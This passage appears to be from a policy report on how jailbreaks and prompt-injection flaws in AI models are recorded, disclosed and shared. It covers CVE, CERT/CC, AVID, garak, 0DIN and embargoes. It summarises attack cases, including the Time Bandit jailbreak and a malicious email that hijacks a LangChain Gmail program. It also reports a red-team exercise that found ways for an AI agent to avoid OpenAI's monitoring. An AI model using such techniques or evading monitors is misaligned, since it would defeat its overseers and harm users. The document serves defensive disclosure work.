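*Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) found that vendors disagree about which AI-specific flaws to acknowledge. NVIDIA, which makes AI chips and releases models, argues against CVE numbers for individual models. It says CVE should track "discrete, fixable weaknesses", while attacks such as copying a model through its answers work on any model that attackers can access without restriction. In NVIDIA's view, a record for each model would only repeat that AI models are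 vulnerable to known kinds of attack. It blames model copying mostly on unrestricted queries or overly detailed outputs, which the application's owner can limit.

This argument is persuasive for whole classes of attack, but less so for a particular jailbreak that a developer can mostly block. Anthropic's retrained classifier blocked nearly every attempt to use the technique that Amazon's researchers had reported, so that weakness looks discrete and largely fixable. A shared name would have helped other developers check their own models for it, even though users had nothing to patch.

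### Guidance and disputes

The CVE Program has been trying to clarify its position on AI. In January 2025, its AI working group reported on a survey that asked members when they would assign CVE numbers, which had "surprisingly mixed results" (CVE Program, 2025). By October the group had drafted a playbook covering prompt injection and flaws in how software loads model files. The group thought most issues arose in applications rather than in the models themselves, according to minutes from the CVE Board (2025). The Board was still discussing whether to publish the guidance as a white paper or a blog post.

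Even when a flaw is in an application, people may disagree about whose application it is. A record published in July 2025 describes a prompt injection flaw in LangChain, a toolkit for building AI applications. A malicious email could make a program that used LangChain's Gmail component run the attacker's code. NVD's *CVE-2025-46059 Detail* marks the record as disputed. The supplier says the problem came from code a user had written without following LangChain's security practices (GCVE, 2025).

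Both sides may have a point, since a toolkit's developer can't prevent every unsafe use, but a safer default would protect users if many of them make the same mistake. Someone deciding whether to act needs to know how their own program uses the Gmail component, and a "disputed" tag doesn't supply that information. The CVE Board discussed having a panel make final decisions on such records, while some people preferred to keep publishing both views and let users decide. Publishing both views seems better for AI flaws, at least until there is more agreement about where a toolkit developer's responsibility ends.

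### One jailbreak on several companies' models

CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has published notes on jailbreaks that CVE might not accept. One of them, *ChatGPT-4o contains security bypass vulnerability through time and search functions* (2025), describes Time Bandit, an attack that relies on questions about a historical period. An attacker could start it through the search function or by prompting the model directly, so a retest with search switched off would check only one of these routes.

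Three months later, CERT/CC's note *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025) covered two techniques that worked with nearly the same wording on products from many companies. One affected eight products, including ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, and the other affected seven. CERT/CC gave each technique a single number. Under CVE's rules, products should get separate numbers unless they share the vulnerable code. The eight chatbots presumably run different models, so CVE could have ended up with eight records for one technique. CERT/CC's arrangement is more useful to a defender, who can see at once that the same technique works on other products.

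The results are much less useful, since the note gives no model versions or success rates. It says various vendors changed their services to stop the jailbreaks, but doesn't name them or say whether anyone retested the services. Six of the seven companies with a listed status are marked "Unknown" and had sent no statement. The machine-readable copy of a note by CERT/CC's Christopher Cullen includes a warning that such notes primarily identify vendors rather than specific products.

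DeepSeek, the seventh company, is listed as "Not Affected" by one of the jailbreaks, although the same note lists its product as affected. In its statement, DeepSeek calls the report a traditional jailbreak rather than an "architectural-level vulnerability" and promises to keep improving the model's protection. It seems to have disputed how the attack was classified but not that it worked. A registry should therefore record whether an attack worked separately from whether the vendor considers it a vulnerability.

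### Forms for reporting flaws

*Coordinated Flaw Disclosure for AI* (2024) proposes the broader term "flaw" for unexpected behaviour outside a model's intended design and scope. Flaws would include biased answers, which usually don't meet CVE's definition of a vulnerability. The definition of a flaw depends on the developer having stated what the model is for. If a company describes its chatbot only as a general assistant, almost any behaviour could arguably be within its scope.

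*Establishing Minimum Elements for Effective Vulnerability Management in AI Software* (2024) stays closer to CVE. Its proposed record includes an identifier, the model's type and version, the weakness, the root cause, the impact, a severity score and the affected products. Most of these fields would be easy to fill in for the GitLab flaw. For a jailbreak, the root cause may be only a guess, and none of the fields would show that the attack worked in 12 of 40 attempts.

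*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes a form that handles chance better. The reporter gives the system and its version, when the flaw occurred and when it was reported, a description, and the policy or expectation that the behaviour violates. A session identifier helps the developer find the exchange in its logs, where it could identify the exact model version even if the reporter never knew it. Other fields describe how severe and common the flaw is, and who it could affect.

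For a hazard that hasn't yet caused a known incident, the reporter also attaches example inputs and outputs, material for repeating the test, and a statistical argument that the flaw is real. For the invented March test, these attachments would include the 40 answers and the rules the two judges used. The form describes a flaw as it was when somebody reported it, so a registry would still have to add the April retest and any later ones. The form is also a lot of work for an ordinary user who has seen one alarming answer. A registry could accept a short report from that person and have its own staff do the 40 tries.

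### Rating how bad a jailbreak is

Anthropic is developing a severity scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners so that companies and governments can describe a jailbreak's risk consistently. The draft applies only to jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks and runs from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), with each level several times worse than the last. Anthropic adds up scores on four axes:

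- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. A zero here makes the whole rating zero.
- Breadth is how many different targets or offensive tasks the technique works on.
- Ease of weaponization is how little effort and skill it takes to turn the technique into a working attack.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique.

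The total sets a minimum, which reviewers can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak had already revealed a serious new flaw in widely used software, or if the developer had no quick way to block the jailbreak.

Publishing an entry can raise a jailbreak's severity rating on this scale, because a technique gets the full score for discoverability once it is public and zero if a trusted reporter keeps it confidential. The score for capability gain falls as ordinary tools improve, so the Log4Shell jailbreak in Anthropic's example would score zero today. Each rating therefore needs a date and a note of whether the technique was public at the time.

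The breadth axis doesn't count how many companies' models a jailbreak works on. CERT/CC called its two jailbreaks low in severity on their own but thought the risk was higher because they affected so many services. Success rate isn't an axis either. Attackers can automate retries, which makes this omission less serious, but a registry should still record the rate separately, because a jailbreak that fails 99 times in 100 gives the developer many chances to notice the attempts and block the account.

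### Catalogues of techniques

MITRE's ATLAS catalogue classifies attacks on AI systems by tactic (what the attacker is trying to achieve) and technique (how they do it). By February 2026 it had 84 techniques under 16 tactics, according to Last Week in AI. Recent additions deal with AI agents and include publishing a poisoned tool for agents to use. OWASP, a software security non-profit, lists the ten main risks for applications built on language models, with prompt injection at the top.

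Both catalogues go out of date slowly because their entries are abstract. Rewording a jailbreak 500 times gives MITRE no reason to change ATLAS. New entries are more likely when AI systems gain new abilities, as happened with agents, and that happens much less often than someone writing a new prompt. Updating the catalogues once or twice a year may be enough.

The same abstraction means that neither list can be used to detect an attack. A program can't compare an incoming prompt with ATLAS's description of the technique "LLM Jailbreak", for example. That description would also fit the invented attack equally well in March, when it worked 30% of the time, and in April, when it failed every time.

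The catalogues are more useful for planning. A company with 500 test prompts could sort them by technique and find that nearly all are role-play and none hide instructions in a document. It would then know which attacks to look for next. If separate collections of jailbreaks also labelled their entries with ATLAS techniques and MITRE's weakness numbers, users could group related entries even where the collections use different names. They would still need the exact prompts and test results to identify duplicates.

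## Who collects AI attacks now, and who may see them

Many people who collect jailbreaks restrict who can see the exact prompts. The AI Vulnerability Database is open to everyone, but Mozilla's bug bounty programme, 0DIN, keeps its live feed of attacks behind a login and publishes some of them later. AI companies probably hold the largest collections, in records of their own traffic that hardly any outsiders can read.

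### Public collections

The AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) comes closest to a CVE List for AI. A US non-profit, the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, runs it, and anyone can submit a report. Majumdar's *What's New in AVID* describes a 2026 relaunch that narrowed the scope to general-purpose AI and added 277 reports, with a new release promised every one to two weeks. By 17 March, the report numbers for 2026 had passed 470, according to AVID's *Database*.

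That total is a poor measure of how many attacks AVID covers. The first 58 reports of the year repeat existing CVE records, many of them for ordinary flaws in AI software, such as missing permission checks. The next 66 describe jailbreaks and prompt injections, and at least four of these have the same titles as entries 0DIN has published. Many of the remaining reports are results from an automated scanner called garak, with a separate report for each test on each model. Running 190 tests on ten models would add 1,900 reports even if nobody had discovered a new attack.

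Sixty of the 66 jailbreak and prompt injection reports have the same date, 19 February 2026, which is presumably when somebody imported them, so a researcher couldn't use those dates to test a detector on attacks newer than its training data.

AVID distinguishes between reports, which document a single occurrence with evidence, and vulnerabilities, which are recurring failures. It has paused adding vulnerabilities because people disagree about what counts as one in AI, so users have to work out which reports describe the same technique. Early contributors disliked the long submission form, so AVID now offers an AI agent that drafts a report from a web address. This should speed up submissions, but the draft may repeat mistakes from the web page. AVID lists 13 team members on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets, but doesn't say how many of them work on the records.

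The AI Incident Database also accepts reports from anyone, but it records harms and near harms from AI systems in use, whether or not anybody attacked them. It added 109 incident numbers between February and April 2026, according to *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026). The next roundup (Atherton, 2026) counts 148 more by the end of July, which took the numbering to 1618. Many of the incidents were old ones that the editors had just found, so the increase doesn't show that AI became more harmful. Atherton had been searching Balkan news sources for incidents that the database had missed, and one batch included a large group from Kosovo.

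This database excludes jailbreaks that nobody has used to cause harm, so it can't serve as a list of attacks. It could help a maintainer decide which attacks to review first, as CISA's catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities does for software, but the warning would come late because the lag is long and variable.

garak, a free scanner from NVIDIA, is a collection that people can run. Its probes send a model prompts designed to make it fail, and its detectors check the answers. Version 0.18.0, the current one on 5 December 2026, has more than 190 probes, according to NVIDIA's *garak, LLM vulnerability scanner*. Outsiders can contribute new ones. The release dates in piwheels' *garak* were about five weeks apart on average between January 2024 and March 2025, with a longest gap of 80 days. Users who don't want to wait can install the development version.

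By default, garak tries each prompt five times. If an attack works 30% of the time, five tries have an 83% chance of producing at least one success. If it works 7% of the time, the chance is only 30%, so garak often misses weak attacks. Some of its probes are old, including a version of the "Do Anything Now" jailbreak and stored results from attack programs such as GCG. These old probes suit a developer checking that a new model hasn't lost its protection against them.

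Maintainers updated AVID, the AI Incident Database and garak in 2026. JailbreakChat is dormant, and the JailbreaksOverTime dataset has no prompts from after 2023.

### Collections for members and customers

0DIN pays researchers for new attacks on AI models and applications. A jailbreak must be unpublished and must work on the latest generation of a model. The rules that 0DIN updated on 2 October 2026 set out the process:

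1. The researcher sends a short summary, and 0DIN replies within three business days on whether the flaw is in scope.
2. The researcher sends the full details and keeps them confidential while 0DIN tries to validate them, normally within two weeks.
3. If the two sides agree a contract, 0DIN pays the researcher and tries to contact the vendor, which can ask for the full report.
4. 0DIN publishes a flaw in a model once it decides that the flaw no longer materially affects mainstream models.

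For applications, however, a vendor that responds gets up to 120 days to fix the problem before 0DIN publishes it. If 0DIN can't reach the vendor after three attempts over two weeks, it publishes within 30 days.

0DIN also has a rule for duplicate discoveries: if a second report of a flaw of medium or higher severity arrives within seven days of the first, the researchers split the bounty. Keeping a jailbreak secret may therefore not prevent other people from finding it.

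Defenders can log in to see 0DIN's threat feed. In June 2026, 0DIN announced in its *Product Updates* that the feed was also available inside PyRIT, Microsoft's tool for testing AI systems. A month earlier, it released a collection of its public disclosures on Hugging Face. An overview by 0DIN lists 31 disclosures, 29 of which affected more than one model. 0DIN also offers a free scanner with 179 probes.

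The publication rule deliberately keeps 0DIN's public list out of date, at least for attacks on models. 0DIN publishes a jailbreak only after judging that it no longer matters much for mainstream models. The list can still help people who study jailbreaks or run older models, but it gives defenders poor coverage of current attacks. A jailbreak that developers never fix might stay unpublished indefinitely. Model developers face no equivalent of the 120-day limit that puts pressure on application vendors.

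The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has a narrower membership. Its members agreed in 2025 to share information about vulnerabilities and threats with one another. That information probably reaches the companies that run the most widely used models, but a start-up that builds a chatbot on an open model gets no direct benefit.

The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 called for something broader, an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center modelled on the centres through which banks, hospitals and water companies already exchange warnings. In February 2026 the plan for the center was still a draft memo with no launch date, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). Officials were trying not to duplicate what private groups already did. CISA (2025) had already published a playbook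 for its partners with a procedure for sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities, but using it is voluntary.

Several related projects followed. A June 2026 executive order called for a clearinghouse for software flaws and patches, which the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* compares to the planned centre. The White House launched the clearinghouse in July as Gold Eagle. At the launch, the White House had not specified which agency would run it day to day or how it would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). In October President Trump announced a task force to coordinate the government's work with AI companies and infrastructure operators. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges*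 (Geller, 2026) pointed out that CISA was missing from the task force.

Gold Eagle collects software flaws, many of which AI may find. EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting* (2026) describes a November discussion about getting banks, energy companies and emergency services to report attacks that use AI. Collecting attacks on AI models is a different task, and a jailbreak could easily fall outside both efforts.

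Companies also worry about the legal consequences of sharing. The Department of Homeland Security has set up a new council for discussing threats to infrastructure, but it lacks the liability protections of the council it replaces, according to Health-ISAC's *DHS Revives Critical Infrastructure Threat Sharing, Without the Legal Shield Industry Wants*. An AI company might be even more cautious, since a report that its model helped someone commit a crime could become evidence against it.

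In August 2026 an alliance of more than 120 organisations convened by NVIDIA proposed the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE). Muncaster (2026), in *NVIDIA Group Proposes SAFE Initiative for Agentic Threat Intel Sharing*, reports that members would confidentially share incidents and near misses, and that no single vendor could control the findings. SAFE might then publish reusable tests and detection rules. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs expects the near misses to be the most valuable part, because nobody otherwise hears about an AI agent that tries to get past a restriction and fails. That seems right, but a company has little reason to report a failed attempt that nobody outside the company noticed unless it trusts SAFE to keep the report confidential.

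### Private collections

A large AI company can see the attacks people try on its models, including many that are never posted publicly. Privacy restrictions keep the company from sharing its chat logs, because users type personal information into chatbots, and it would be difficult to remove from millions of conversations.

Companies also receive reports directly. OpenAI (2026) started a bounty programme in March for abuse and safety risks that don't qualify as security vulnerabilities. Evaluators keep their own sets of attacks, such as the ones FAR.AI withheld from its leaderboard and the official prompts that MLCommons keeps secret. Outsiders usually can't tell how many attacks these collections contain, how old they are or how many still work.

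| Collection | Size | Sign of recent activity | Who may submit | Who may see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AVID | More than 470 reports numbered for 2026 | Reports dated 17 March 2026 | Anyone | Everyone |
| AI Incident Database | Incident numbers up to 1618 | Roundup posted 11 August 2026 | Anyone | Everyone, with early access for partners |
| garak | More than 190 probes | Version 0.18.0, current on 5 December 2026 | Anyone who writes a probe | Everyone |
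| 0DIN | 31 disclosures on its overview page, plus the feed | Rules updated 2 October 2026 | Adults outside sanctioned countries who don't work for the vendor | Everyone for published flaws, users with a login for the feed |
| AI companies' traffic and bounty reports | Mostly undisclosed | Continuous | Users, without meaning to, and invited or paid testers | The company and selected outsiders |

The early access is part of a one-year trial with AI safety and compliance organisations, described in AI Incident Database's *Funding the AIID*.

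### A "roadmap for DNS Abuse"

People argued about publishing lists of attacks long before anyone collected jailbreaks. In January 2022, Bill Jouris was helping to prepare an ICANN report with an appendix of confusable characters. He asked colleagues to remove the whole appendix, because if it were public it would become "a roadmap for DNS Abuse" that gave anyone specific suggestions for deceptive names (Jouris, 2022). He still wanted the committee that would review similar domain names to get the list another way.

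For lookalike letters in general, I think secrecy would be a mistake.

Attackers can find lookalike characters by eye or, as paultendo did, with a program that runs in minutes. Every website that accepts usernames may need the list, and there is no practical way to share it with all of them confidentially. The Unicode Consortium had also published its own file for years, so an attacker who never saw ICANN's appendix would still have had plenty of examples.

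Jouris's proposal was more reasonable than it first appears, though, because one committee would decide on the names in question. If the committee had the list, publishing it would have protected few additional people. Secrecy is most useful when a few defenders can fix a problem for everyone and attackers would struggle to find it themselves.

A jailbreak on a hosted model often meets the first of these conditions, because the developer can update a detector on its own servers without users installing anything. Whether it meets the second depends on the jailbreak. Secrecy could considerably delay the use of one that took an expert several weeks to find, but it achieves very little if people already share the trick on Reddit.

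Developers of open models can't update copies that other people have downloaded, so a published jailbreak may keep working on those copies for years. Someone who has downloaded a model can usually retrain it to stop refusing, so they don't need a jailbreak. The risk is to the many small companies that offer chatbots based on open models, because their users normally can't change the model. Publication would hurt these companies if they never updated anything, but they also need the list most, since few of them can afford to find attacks themselves.

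Publishing a list also lets outsiders correct its mistakes, as Piet and colleagues did with JailbreakHub's labels. But a public list becomes much less useful as a test once developers train on it.

### What an embargo can do

An embargo is an agreement to keep a flaw secret until a fix is ready. It can fail if word leaks early, as happened in October 2026 with two critical flaws in PHP, the programming language that runs an estimated 70% of websites. Security researchers had found the flaws using OpenAI and Google models, and PHP released emergency fixes on 21 October, according to The Next Web's *PHP rushes out emergency patches* (2026). Many people feared that attackers with AI would move faster than the fixes, and the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites, as TechTarget describes in *PHP2Shell postmortem* (2026).

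By 26 October, attackers had broken into a researcher's deliberately vulnerable decoy servers, but nobody had reported mass exploitation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive* (2026). The embargo may have helped, but website owners may also have patched quickly because of the publicity, or the flaws may have been hard to exploit at scale.

An embargo gives maintainers time to write and test a fix without revealing to attackers where to look. It can't stop an outsider from finding the same flaw, and that risk is higher when researchers and attackers can use similar AI models. Even a rumour of a flaw may help attackers decide which program to search. Servers also stay vulnerable after the fix is released until someone installs it. The leak did help site owners who heard about the flaws, because they could take precautions before they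 had a patch.

AI tools create another way for secrets to leak. In April 2026 Jeremy Stanley, who works on open-source projects, raised this concern about embargoed reports in a message that Greg (2026) answered on a security mailing list. Maintainers were using AI services to develop fixes and write advisories. A maintainer who pastes an unpublished flaw into a public chatbot has shown it to another company, whatever that company does with it.

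A jailbreak embargo has an advantage over PHP's, since the developer of a hosted model can apply a fix for all its users at once. But most of 0DIN's published attacks affected several models, so several companies would need to know about them. If each organisation had a 2% chance of leaking a secret, the chance of at least one leak would be about 15% with eight organisations and 91% with 120. The 2% is invented, and organisations probably differ a great deal, but a group as large as SAFE's backers couldn't keep all the details secret for long if every member received them.

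### Releasing an attack in stages

A maintainer doesn't have to choose between publishing everything and publishing nothing. One workable arrangement would have three levels:

| Level | Contents | Who may see it | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public technique | A general description, the affected models and the latest test result | Everyone | Once the maintainer has confirmed the attack and warned the developers |
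| Restricted examples | A few exact prompts and the full test results | Vetted developers, detector companies and researchers | Immediately |
| Delayed release | The exact prompts | Everyone | After a fix, or after a deadline |

The public description has to be too vague to work as instructions. This can be difficult, because some jailbreaks are little more than one idea, and a skilled attacker could rebuild the prompt from a one-sentence description. In those cases the maintainer could at first publish only the broad family of attack. The maintainer could also make the restricted prompts less dangerous than the originals by attaching the exploit to a mild request that models normally refuse. A leak would then reveal the trick but not a request for something like a weapon.

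If jailbreaks have a three-month half-life, as in the earlier model, a public list released after a 120-day delay could cover at most about 40% of current attacks. With a two-week delay, it could cover up to about 90%. AMTSO's delay for malware samples is only 24 hours.

A long delay therefore leaves everyone except vetted companies with old entries. This may be acceptable for a few very dangerous jailbreaks, but I don't see a good case for it when a technique is already public. Attackers can find it anyway, and the small companies left off the restricted list are the least likely to have seen it.

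The maintainer also has to vet those who want access. Selling access is simple and helps pay for the work, but a customer's ability to pay is a poor measure of whether it needs the prompts or will keep them safe. A university group in Nairobi that studies jailbreaks in Swahili may be more useful to the registry than a large company that never looks at the feed. The maintainer could accept research groups recommended by existing participants, and record who received each prompt so that it could investigate leaks.

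A publication deadline should probably apply even if a developer hasn't fixed the problem, as it does for applications at 0DIN. Without a deadline, a developer could keep a weakness off the public list by not fixing it. The maintainer could extend the deadline when publication would be unusually dangerous, but would then have to say publicly that it was withholding an entry.

### Letting outsiders check a private collection

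Even with tiered access, AI companies will keep some attacks private. In October and November 2026, two companies gave outside evaluators a kind of access that could be used to check such private collections.

Anthropic announced on 15 October that six staff from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to an employee's. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company compares them to the examiners who work inside banks. Anthropic can't veto the METR staff's reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

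OpenAI followed in mid-November by making agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently. However, OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026).

Some evidence suggests that this sort of access works. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026) describes a three-week test by one researcher from METR and one from Redwood Research. They found several ways for an AI agent to avoid OpenAI's monitoring, and learned that the company wasn't monitoring its reinforcement learning runs when the test began. An outsider with only a public account could hardly have discovered that gap. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring to those runs for its most capable models.

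If the agreed scope included a company's attack collection, an evaluator could measure its coverage without publishing any prompts. For example, if the evaluator took 200 recent attacks from outside sources and found 160 in the collection, coverage of those sources would be 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 74% to 85%. The evaluator could also use the company's logs to measure the time between an attack's first appearance and its entry in the collection. None of these figures would help an attacker much, so the company would have little reason to redact them.

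An evaluator with access to two companies' lists of attacks could estimate how many both had missed. If one company listed 300 techniques, the other listed 200, and 60 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 300 × 200 / 60, or 1,000. Together, the two companies would know only 440. The method assumes that a technique on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. This is probably false, because both companies will notice popular attacks, and the true total would then be higher than 1,000. METR works inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, but its confidentiality agreements might well forbid such a comparison unless both companies consented.

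A delay in publication would do more harm here than a redaction. With a three-month half-life, a report held back for three months would describe a collection's coverage when half of today's attacks were still unknown. The comparison with bank examiners is also imperfect, because a bank can't choose its examiners or ask them to leave, while an AI company that invites an evaluator can presumably decline to renew the arrangement.

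## Who pays for maintenance, and what happens when the money stops

An outside evaluator can find out how out of date a list of attacks is, but someone still has to pay for the updates. That funding is hard to secure even for public lists that thousands of companies depend on. JailbreakChat stopped in 2024, and a year later the CVE Program came within a day of losing its contract.

### Why a shared list is hard to fund

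Suppose a public list of attacks costs $1 million a year to maintain and saves each of 5,000 companies $1,000 a year. The list is worth maintaining, and $200 from each company would cover the cost. But a company that pays nothing can download the same list, so each has a reason to let the others pay. If only 500 companies pay, each must pay $2,000, twice what the list saves it, and would do better to stop paying too.

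A government can fund a registry for everyone, as the US does with CVE, or a company can charge for access to its list, as antivirus vendors do. But an extra user costs the maintainer almost nothing, so if the price keeps a small clinic from subscribing, the clinic is less safe and the maintainer saves very little.

Research grants tend to favour creating new lists over maintaining old ones. A grant normally pays for a stated result by a fixed date, and a new dataset is a result researchers can publish. A routine update to somebody else's dataset is much harder to publish, though it may do more for defenders. Suppose one team spends its whole budget on a list covering 90% of current attacks and then stops, while another covers 60% but releases weekly updates, each a week out of date when released. If attacks have a three-month half-life, the abandoned list would average about 11% coverage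 over the next three years, and the maintained one about 55%.

The half-life is only illustrative, and a detector trained on the abandoned list might go out of date more slowly, as Piet and colleagues' detector did. But reviewers usually judge a dataset when it comes out, which is when the abandoned list looks better.

### The contract scare of April 2025

MITRE runs CVE under a contract with the US Department of Homeland Security, which pays through CISA. On 15 April 2025, a letter became public in which Yosry Barsoum, a vice president of MITRE, warned the CVE Board that the contract for CVE and several related programmes would expire the next day. KrebsOnSecurity reported that the existing records would stay online, but that MITRE would add no new ones after 16 April.

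Scanners would have kept running but missed more and more flaws. The list would have fallen behind by about 130 records a day at 2025's average rate, and by more than 570 a day at the rate of November 2026. Vendors could still have announced flaws on their own websites, but Matt Tait of the security company Corellium pointed out that companies would then have had to monitor many separate places for news.

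CISA exercised a contract option that evening and confirmed it the next morning, according to HSToday's *CISA Extends CVE Program Contract With MITRE for 11 Months, Avoiding Disruption*. At a meeting that afternoon, CVE Board members heard that there would be no interruption and discussed how to prevent a repeat.

CISA later denied that money had been the problem. In *Statement from Matt Hartman on the CVE Program*, the agency's acting head of cybersecurity blamed "a contract administration issue" and said CISA had resolved it before the contract lapsed. This is plausible, because Barsoum's letter also mentioned an expiring "contracting pathway", and CISA needed only an evening to exercise the option. But MITRE referred to "incremental funding" in its statement on 16 April, and several people close to the programme told KrebsOnSecurity that its budget had been in doubt until the last minute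 on earlier occasions.

Users would have been affected the same way whether the renewal was signed late or the money had run out. But the cause affects the remedy, because a bigger budget wouldn't help if officials still left the renewal until the final day. The NVD's own contract lapsed in 2024 without a last-minute rescue.

On the morning of 16 April, several CVE Board members announced a non-profit called the CVE Foundation to take over the programme's work. In a press release, they said Board members had long worried that a resource used worldwide was tied to a single government sponsor. The Record reports that the foundation wanted international coordination and money from several public and private sources. But the foundation had not said where the money would come from, and its day-old website contained only the press release. If the contract had lapsed that night, the foundation could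 hardly have run CVE the next morning.

### A protected budget with secret terms

The 11-month extension was due to run out in March 2026. In January, the CVE Board heard that there was "no funding cliff in March" and that planning extended well beyond then. CSO Online's *CVE program funding secured, easing fears of repeat crisis* (2026) reported in March that CISA and MITRE had renegotiated the contract. According to its sources, CVE no longer had to compete for leftover money and now had a protected line in CISA's budget.

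Pete Allor, who sits on the Board and helped found the CVE Foundation, called this "a huge change". Allor had been working on an alternative to CISA's control, which makes the praise somewhat more credible. The foundation began to reconsider its plans.

Few people know what the contract says. A source close to the programme described it to CSO Online as "a mystery contract with a mystery number". One Board member has repeatedly asked to see the contract, and MITRE has refused, citing legal protections. A freedom of information request has gone unanswered.

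The best public figure for CVE's funding is about $40 million, which KrebsOnSecurity found in federal spending records as the amount awarded in 2024. It is a poor guide to CVE's annual cost because the contract also covers related programmes and the award may not match a year's spending. The Institute for Security and Technology's *CVE at a Crossroads* criticises the fact that neither the annual budget nor the status of the programme's intellectual property is public. The status of the intellectual property would matter a great deal if another organisation had to take over quickly.

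Without the current budget figure, outsiders can't tell whether funding has kept pace with the work. If the budget were still $40 million, spending per new record would have fallen from about $840 in 2025 to about $370 in 2026. That might be fine, since the numbering authorities write most of the records at their own expense, but MITRE still has to run the systems and handle disputes.

The new arrangement also doesn't seem to have ended the yearly renewal. In July, Tod Beardsley, another Board member, wrote for runZero (2026) that CISA still paid for CVE year by year. The protected budget line makes CVE less likely to lose funding to other projects, but it may do less to prevent another administrative slip.

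Two members of Congress have tried to make the programme more stable through an amendment to the annual defence bill. Money for CVE would remain available until CISA spent it, instead of expiring at the end of the financial year, and CISA could accept voluntary contributions from abroad. The amendment would also place CVE explicitly under US government control and create a 15-member board, with CISA's director appointing the rotating members. Beardsley liked the idea of a board with real authority, but worried that other countries might respond by setting up their own numbering systems.

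The House Rules Committee cleared the amendment for debate on 29 June 2026. The next day the full House voted down the terms for debating the whole bill, so it had not decided on the amendment when Beardsley wrote. In August, CISA officials warned against rules that could make the programme less adaptable, according to *A key cybersecurity system is getting a closer look from Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026).

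CISA argues that it should stay in charge of CVE. In its vision for the programme, published in September 2025, it promises "conflict-free and vendor-neutral stewardship" and data that stays free. SecurityWeek reports that CISA opposes privatising the programme. A vendor that paid for the list might want its own flaws to look less serious, but a government can also have its own interests. The NVD, for example, gave priority to software that US agencies use.

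A funded programme can still lose the people who look after it. Only one of CISA's three representatives on the CVE Board, Lindsey Cerkovnik, attended the meeting in August 2026. Two months later, DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *CISA vulnerability response chief departing agency after nearly six years* that Cerkovnik was leaving the agency. Starks had already noted that some experts questioned CISA's stewardship because of its budget cuts.

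### Would several payers be safer?

The Institute for Security and Technology wants governments, philanthropies and industry to share the cost of a successor to CVE. The successor would only number and catalogue flaws, and each country or region could pay for any further analysis it needed.

A rough calculation supports sharing the cost. If each payer has a 5% chance of missing a payment in any year, a registry with one payer has a 5% chance of losing all its income that year. With ten equal payers, the chance that at least one misses a payment is about 40%, but the chance that four or more do is only about one in 1,000. The registry would often lose 10% of its income, which is unpleasant but survivable. This calculation assumes the payers are independent, but a recession could make many of them cut spending together. Each would also be tempted to let the others pay.

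A commenter on KrebsOnSecurity's article suggested charging companies for each CVE record about their products. This would raise money from the companies whose flaws create the work, but it would also discourage them from reporting flaws they find themselves. Google, for example, finds many of Chrome's flaws and could escape the fee by fixing them without telling anyone. A fee based on company size, rather than the number of records, would avoid this problem.

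### European fallbacks and the cost of a second number

In May 2025, a month after the scare, the European Union launched its own vulnerability database, run by its cybersecurity agency, ENISA. The database builds on CVE numbers, so it could only partly replace CVE if CVE stopped. It could keep the old records available and publish information about new flaws, but those flaws would need numbers from somewhere else unless Europe's own numbers came into common use.

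ENISA also works inside the CVE Program, where it supervises some of the numbering authorities. VulNow, a Dutch company, became one of these authorities in July (VulNow, 2026). ENISA told CSO Online that it remained committed to CVE, although it couldn't see how the programme was funded.

GCVE, which The Stack reported on alongside the CVE Foundation, is a decentralised system run from Luxembourg by CIRCL. Participating organisations can number flaws without getting the numbers from a central body. GCVE keeps existing CVE numbers in a slightly longer form. The Revive flaw, for instance, is both CVE-2025-55129 and GCVE-0-2025-55129, and a program can convert one to the other. If MITRE stopped issuing numbers, GCVE's participants could keep numbering flaws.

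If two organisations number the same flaw separately and nobody links the numbers, a bank might get one alert from its scanner and another from a supplier, and have to work out whether they describe the same problem. If 2% of the 17,223 records from November 2026 had a second, unlinked number, every organisation that follows the whole list would have about 344 to check. At 15 minutes each, that is 86 hours of work for the month. One organisation could match the numbers for everyone, but somebody would have to pay for that work too.

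A central programme can at least correct mistakes such as duplicate numbers. In April 2025 the CVE Board discussed a numbering authority that had assigned new numbers to flaws other authorities had already numbered. After its supervising body contacted it, the authority promptly rejected its duplicates. Participants in a decentralised system could agree to do the same, but there may be nobody with the power to make them do it.

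Political pressure could also lead to separate European and American numbering systems. Some Europeans don't want to depend on a system that the US government funds. CSO Online reports early discussions about changing the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a law on the security of digital products, to refer to an ENISA identifier. A company that needed one number for European regulators and another for American customers would have to keep both up to date.

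Even so, a fallback with linked numbers seems worthwhile. The security company VulnCheck took the smaller precaution of reserving blocks of CVE numbers in case the system faltered. These could have covered only a short interruption, because a block of 1,000 would last less than two days at the November 2026 rate.

### Dues and subscriptions

The Unicode Consortium gets much of its income from member companies' dues, and it had eight full members in mid-2026. These companies need text to work the same way in everyone's products, so they have a good reason to pay even though other companies also benefit. The confusables file is a small part of what they pay for, and it probably survives because it comes with a standard they need anyway.

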